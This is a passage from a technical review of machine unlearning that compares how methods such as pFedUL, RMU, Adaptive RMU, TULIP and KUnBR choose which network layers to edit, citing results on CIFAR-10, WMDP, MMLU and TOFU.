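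This is weak evidence about class unlearning. The forget set was 10% of the training images, chosen because their gradients aligned with the average, and the experiment did not examine features. The paper also has serious inconsistencies. For what appears to be the same test, it gives SRAGU's retain accuracy as 62.98%, 64.86% and 92.98% in different tables. One table gives the CIFAR-10 retrained model a non-zero distance from itself. The printed update lowers the loss on forget images, which would train the network on them, but this is probably a sign error.

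### Measuring a client's share of each layer

The cleanest tests of measured strengths come from federated learning, where many clients train a shared network without pooling their data, and the unlearning task is to forget one client. *pFedUL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2026) records each client's squared gradients during training and calculates the departing client's share of the total at every layer. It edits only the layers where this share is well above average, and edits each in proportion to its share. Using shares cancels out any tendency for all clients to have larger gradients in late layers, and the rule includes no separate term for depth.

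On CIFAR-10 this selected 6 of 17 shared layers. Liu and colleagues compared it with other choices, averaging five runs of each. A membership inference attack should succeed 50% of the time if the network has forgotten the client.

| Layers edited | Attack accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six with the highest shares | 51.1 | 84.2 |
| Six at random | 59.4 | 79.8 |
| Six with the lowest shares | 68.7 | 81.3 |
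| All 17 | 49.8 | 73.1 |

Choosing layers by measurement clearly beat choosing them at random. Adjusting the strength of each of the six chosen layers mattered less. When Liu and colleagues edited all six equally, attack accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 53.6%. Unlike Hatami and colleagues' sweep, these experiments isolate the value of measuring, but they don't support increasing the strength with depth. *SCALE* (2026) likewise ranks layers by how strongly a client has influenced them and edits only the top few, whatever their depth.

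Measurements without a depth factor can still favour late layers. *Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting* (2025) trained clients on very different mixtures of classes and recorded how much each layer changed. In ResNet-18, the most sensitive layers were the last, second-to-last, sixth-to-last and eighth-to-last. In a small vision transformer, they were the last several. This supports a general preference for late layers but not a strength that rises steadily with depth, which would give ResNet-18's seventh-to-last layer more strength than the more sensitive eighth-to-last. The differences between layers also shrank as federated training continued, so a rule based on this measurement would favour late layers less if the measurement came later in training.

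## Which depth works in language models

The argument for giving deeper layers more weight starts from the claim that they hold class-specific features. The argument suits an image classifier because the class to be forgotten is one of the network's outputs. A language model outputs the next token (a word or part of one), but unlearning usually targets a body of knowledge.

A model that must forget that an author was born in 1989 could use that fact to write "1989", to answer "yes" when asked whether the author was born in the eighties, or to pick option B in a multiple-choice test. The last layers prepare a different token each time, and the model also needs each of those tokens to express many facts it should keep, so no single output corresponds to the fact the way one score corresponds to Rottweilers.

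Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, tested where in the network an answer forms. They fine-tuned two copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The original model was trained on all the authors, and the retrained model on all but the 5% in the forget set. While the retrained model processed a question from the forget set, the researchers replaced its activation vector at one layer with the original model's vector from the same layer. The retrained model predicted 61% of the answer tokens without the replacement, since many words in an answer are easy to guess, and all of them with it.

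A transplant at the last layer would succeed trivially because hardly any computation remains, so the informative result is how early transplants start to work. Kim, Shen and colleagues found that answers were already complete at an intermediate layer, which varied widely between tokens. The layers after it could turn the vector into the right word even in a network that had never learned the fact. The researchers conclude that unlearning should act where the answer forms and leave these later "readout" layers unchanged.

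### RMU: a loss at one layer

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a 2024 method, applies its loss at a single layer. It pushes the activations of forget text towards a fixed random vector and holds the activations of retain text in place. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss at layer $l$ as

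$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x\in D_f}\lVert h_l(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in D_r}\lVert h_l(x)-h_l^{\text{original}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length one, $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the retain term. In the terms used for EC, this is a vector of layer weights with a single non-zero entry.

RMU also selects which layers to update. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which updates only layers $l-2$, $l-1$ and $l$ for efficiency. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) instead tunes the choice of trainable layers separately from the choice of layer that carries the loss.

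The standard choice for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 32 layers numbered from 0, is layer 7. Kim, Shen and colleagues report that this layer was chosen through a hyperparameter search, so the choice reflects what scored well rather than a theory about where knowledge is stored. In Huu-Tien and colleagues' comparison, RMU at layer 7 lowered accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, from 63.7% to 28.8% in biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

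### Why a fixed target fails at depth

Huu-Tien and colleagues then varied the layer at which they applied the loss in Zephyr-7B, from layer 3 to layer 31, keeping $c$ at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and did little from layer 11 onwards. This appears to be strong evidence for applying the loss at early layers.

The length of the activations suggests a different explanation. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, which tends to grow longer with depth. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that forget activations in the early layers started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during unlearning. In the middle and late layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length did not change, and the forget loss never converged.

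Suppose an early activation has length 2, a late one has length 30, and both are perpendicular to $u$. If training adds the target vector to each, the early activation ends up 17 degrees from the target's direction, while the late one hardly turns and is still 78 degrees away. To reach the target, training would also have to cancel the original activation, most of which comes from earlier layers that RMU leaves frozen.

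Unlearning may therefore fail at layer 25 only because the target was too short. Activation length confounds any comparison of depths that uses a fixed target or an unscaled distance.

Huu-Tien and colleagues also measured how much adding a fixed amount of noise to the activations disturbs later computation. The relative disturbance shrank with depth, so they infer that later layers need a larger push. This may again be because activation vectors get longer with depth, which makes the same noise a smaller fraction of the vector.

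### Scaling the target to the activation

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces $c$ with $\beta\lVert h_l^{\text{original}}(x)\rVert$, so that the target is always $\beta$ times as long as the original activation. They set $\beta$ to 5. In the example above, both activations would then end up 11 degrees from the target's direction.

On Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered average accuracy at layers 11 to 31 by 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity, compared with RMU. Part of RMU's failure in deeper layers was therefore evidently due to the scaling of its fixed target. However, Adaptive RMU also lowered accuracy by 13.1% and 3.6% at layers 3 to 10, where the fixed target was already long enough. In some of those layers, the new target may simply push activations harder.

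Huu-Tien and colleagues published results at each layer for three more 32-layer models. The table averages them over three ranges of layers.

| Model | Test | Original (%) | Layers 3–10 (%) | Layers 11–20 (%) | Layers 21–31 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | WMDP biology | 64.8 | 40.1 | 28.9 | 46.5 |
| | MMLU | 60.0 | 56.9 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP biology | 71.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 | 62.1 |
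| | MMLU | 62.0 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP biology | 67.3 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 58.7 |
| | MMLU | 58.7 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 |

Scaling did not make all depths work equally well. In all three models, the loss worked worst in the last third of the network. It worked best in the early layers of two models and in the middle layers of Yi-6B. With the loss at layer 19, Yi-6B scored 27.1% on biology and 56.7% on MMLU, nearly the same as at layer 7 (26.1% and 56.5%).

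Results from a single layer are a poor guide to which depth works. Yi-6B scored 26.1% on biology with the loss at layer 7, 63.3% at layer 8 and 26.2% at layer 9. Knowledge is unlikely to be present at layers 7 and 9 but absent at layer 8, so these jumps probably reflect unstable training or an unlucky random vector. Huu-Tien and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

The depth that worked also depended on the subject. With the loss at layer 23 of Mistral-7B, cybersecurity accuracy fell to 27.7%, close to guessing, but biology accuracy stayed at 52.4%. The choice of retain text mattered even more. Replacing Wikipedia text with papers and code from the same fields as the forget text made Adaptive RMU almost useless at most layers of Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on both subjects still fell close to guessing only when the loss was at layer 6 or 10, and in both cases the model also lost about half of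 its MMLU accuracy.

The remaining failures at depth can be explained without assuming that late layers hold little of this knowledge. If every biology question produced a random vector at layer 31, the last layer, the model could only guess, wherever it stored the facts. Yet after unlearning at that layer, Llama-3-8B still scored 70.4% on biology and 62.1% on MMLU, almost exactly as before. Either training failed to move the activations, or it moved them for the scientific papers in the forget set but not for the multiple-choice questions in the test.

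The narrow range of trainable layers, which Huu-Tien and colleagues list as a limitation, could contribute to both problems. A loss at layer 31 can change only layers 29 to 31, and most of the answer has formed by then. In EC, by contrast, the loss at stage 4 updates the whole network.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also found that depth and target length $c$ interact. It tested RMU at layers 11, 22 and 33 with $c$ set to 0, 1 and 5, and it recommends the middle of the network as the default. Unlearning at the deep layer made training unstable, whereas in Huu-Tien and colleagues' sweep, unlearning at deep layers mostly left the model unchanged.

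### A different loss, a different best layer

The layers rank differently under TULIP, the method that Kim, Shen and colleagues based on their transplant experiment. TULIP's forget loss is the squared cosine between the activation and the vector that the model uses to score the correct token. Cosine ignores length, so long activations cannot cause the fault that affected RMU. The gradient also reaches every layer up to the one where the loss is applied.

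When the researchers applied this loss at one fixed layer for the whole forget set, forgetting worked best near the second-to-last layer. They suggest that a deeper loss updates more of the network, and so reaches the layers where more of the answers form. As with EC, a loss applied at a late layer can change earlier layers.

Removing RMU's two restrictions may not fully explain why the best depth moved from early layers to late ones. TULIP's loss also targets a direction that is meaningful mainly near the output, and the sweep was a single run on TOFU, which tests facts about invented people rather than a whole field. Still, the two sweeps show that the best depth depends on the combination of loss, trainable layers and forget set, not on the model alone.

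TULIP chooses a layer for each answer token. It applies the model's final scoring step to the activations at every layer and finds the earliest layer from which the correct token stays ranked first. On TOFU's 5% forget set, choosing layers this way beat every fixed layer. It also raised RMU's forget quality from 0.088 to 0.394 in a single run. Forget quality is a p-value that is higher when the unlearned and retrained models are harder to tell apart.

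TULIP's advantage is less convincing on WMDP. Kim, Shen and colleagues report 37.0% accuracy on biology for TULIP and 45.2% for RMU, both on Zephyr-7B. Huu-Tien and colleagues got 28.8% from RMU on the same model, with higher MMLU accuracy than either method had in the TULIP comparison, so the RMU baseline in that comparison was probably weak.

### Locating the knowledge with gradients

KUnBR, the method in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, uses gradients to choose which layers to act on. It sums the absolute gradient of the loss on forget questions for each layer, groups neighbouring layers into blocks, and picks the blocks with the highest totals. The paper calls this total "knowledge density". Transformer layers are nearly all the same size, so parameter counts do not distort these totals as they do in ResNets.

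After a first round of ordinary unlearning, KUnBR moves one chosen block at a time into a copy of the original model, freezes everything else and trains the block to forget. It then returns the block to the unlearned model. This is meant to stop a few "cover layers" from hiding the knowledge while the rest of the network keeps it.

The paper compares four ways of choosing blocks, which is the closest counterpart in language models to comparing late, early and uniform emphasis. Choosing the blocks nearest the output did worst and did not significantly reduce forget accuracy. Choosing those nearest the input reduced it slightly. Treating all blocks alike did a little better, and choosing by gradient did best.

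There are two reasons for caution. First, the comparison reports only forget accuracy, which measures outputs. Second, the gradient totals surged in the last two layers. The paper treats this surge as a side effect of producing the output, so KUnBR excludes any block containing those layers. That exclusion may well be right, but it is a depth preference set by hand, opposite in direction to those in DAMP and FiCABU. It also implies that a large gradient does not always mean more knowledge.

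*Forgetting Only What Matters* scores each layer by the ratio of its forget gradient to its retain gradient. A layer with forget and retain gradients of 8 and 8 scores 1, while a layer with gradients of 3 and 1 scores 3. The ratio therefore ranks the second layer higher, whereas KUnBR would rank the first higher.

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose layers without using gradients. They add noise to a question until the model gets it wrong, restore one component's activation at a time, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. This identifies the layers whose feed-forward parts contribute most to recalling a fact. KUDA updates a window of those layers and computes its loss at the last layer in the window, so the choice of window sets the depth of both the loss and the update.

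### Forgetting that further training reverses

KUnBR's strongest result is that its unlearning was harder to reverse. On Years, a set of questions about dates, both KUnBR and ordinary gradient-based unlearning reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 25.9%. After further training on some of the forgotten material, accuracy on the rest rose to 68.3% with the ordinary method and 36.0% with KUnBR. The ordinary method had evidently suppressed the answers without removing much of the underlying knowledge.

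Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, explain how this can happen. A small change to the final layers can alter the output probabilities enough to ruin accuracy, while the features in the rest of the network stay intact. Changes spread over many layers also compound. For two layers with parameter matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and changes $E_1$ and $E_2$, ignoring the non-linear steps,

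$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)-W_2W_1=W_2E_1+E_2W_1+E_2E_1.$$

The last term appears only when both layers change. Xu and colleagues argue that large changes across many layers accumulate such terms, which makes the damage harder to reverse.

Their measurements agree with the first half of this account. After a single unlearning request, the features of Yi-6B had a CKA of nearly 1.0 with the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and brief further training restored most of the lost accuracy. After 100 requests with gradient ascent, forget accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 9.1%, but further training brought it back to 80.0%. With a learning rate six times higher, accuracy recovered only to 2.1%, but the model had also lost the knowledge it was meant to keep.

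However, the link to the final layers is a theoretical argument. The experiments vary the learning rate and the number of requests, not the depth of the update. In the single-request test, the small changes in features appeared in both the shallow and final layers. The study gives good reason to distrust an update confined to the final layers, but it does not show that applying the loss there must confine the update to them.

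### Several layers at once

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of rising, uniform and inverted layer weights for a forgetting loss in a language model. RMU, Adaptive RMU and KUDA each apply their forgetting loss at one layer, and TULIP applies it at one layer per token.

TULIP spreads its retain loss over every layer by averaging the squared distance from the original activations with equal weights. Because this distance is not scaled to the size of the activations, equal weights can act like weights that rise steeply with depth. Suppose activations have length 2 at layer 7 and length 20 at layer 28, and both change by 10%. The squared distances are 0.04 and 4, so layer 28 contributes 100 times as much. EC avoids this by scaling its embeddings to length one before computing the forgetting loss. A comparison of layers in language models would need similar scaling, or its results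 would partly reflect how fast activations grow with depth.

The single-layer results are evidence against a general rule that the deepest layers are the best place to forget. They do not overturn EC's result on image models, where rising weights did better than inverted ones on features measured in the last stage. A sweep that moves one loss through the network tests each layer alone, whereas layer weights set how much each of several losses contributes to the same update. An early loss might add nothing if the late loss's gradient already reaches the early layers, or it might remove knowledge that the late loss misses.
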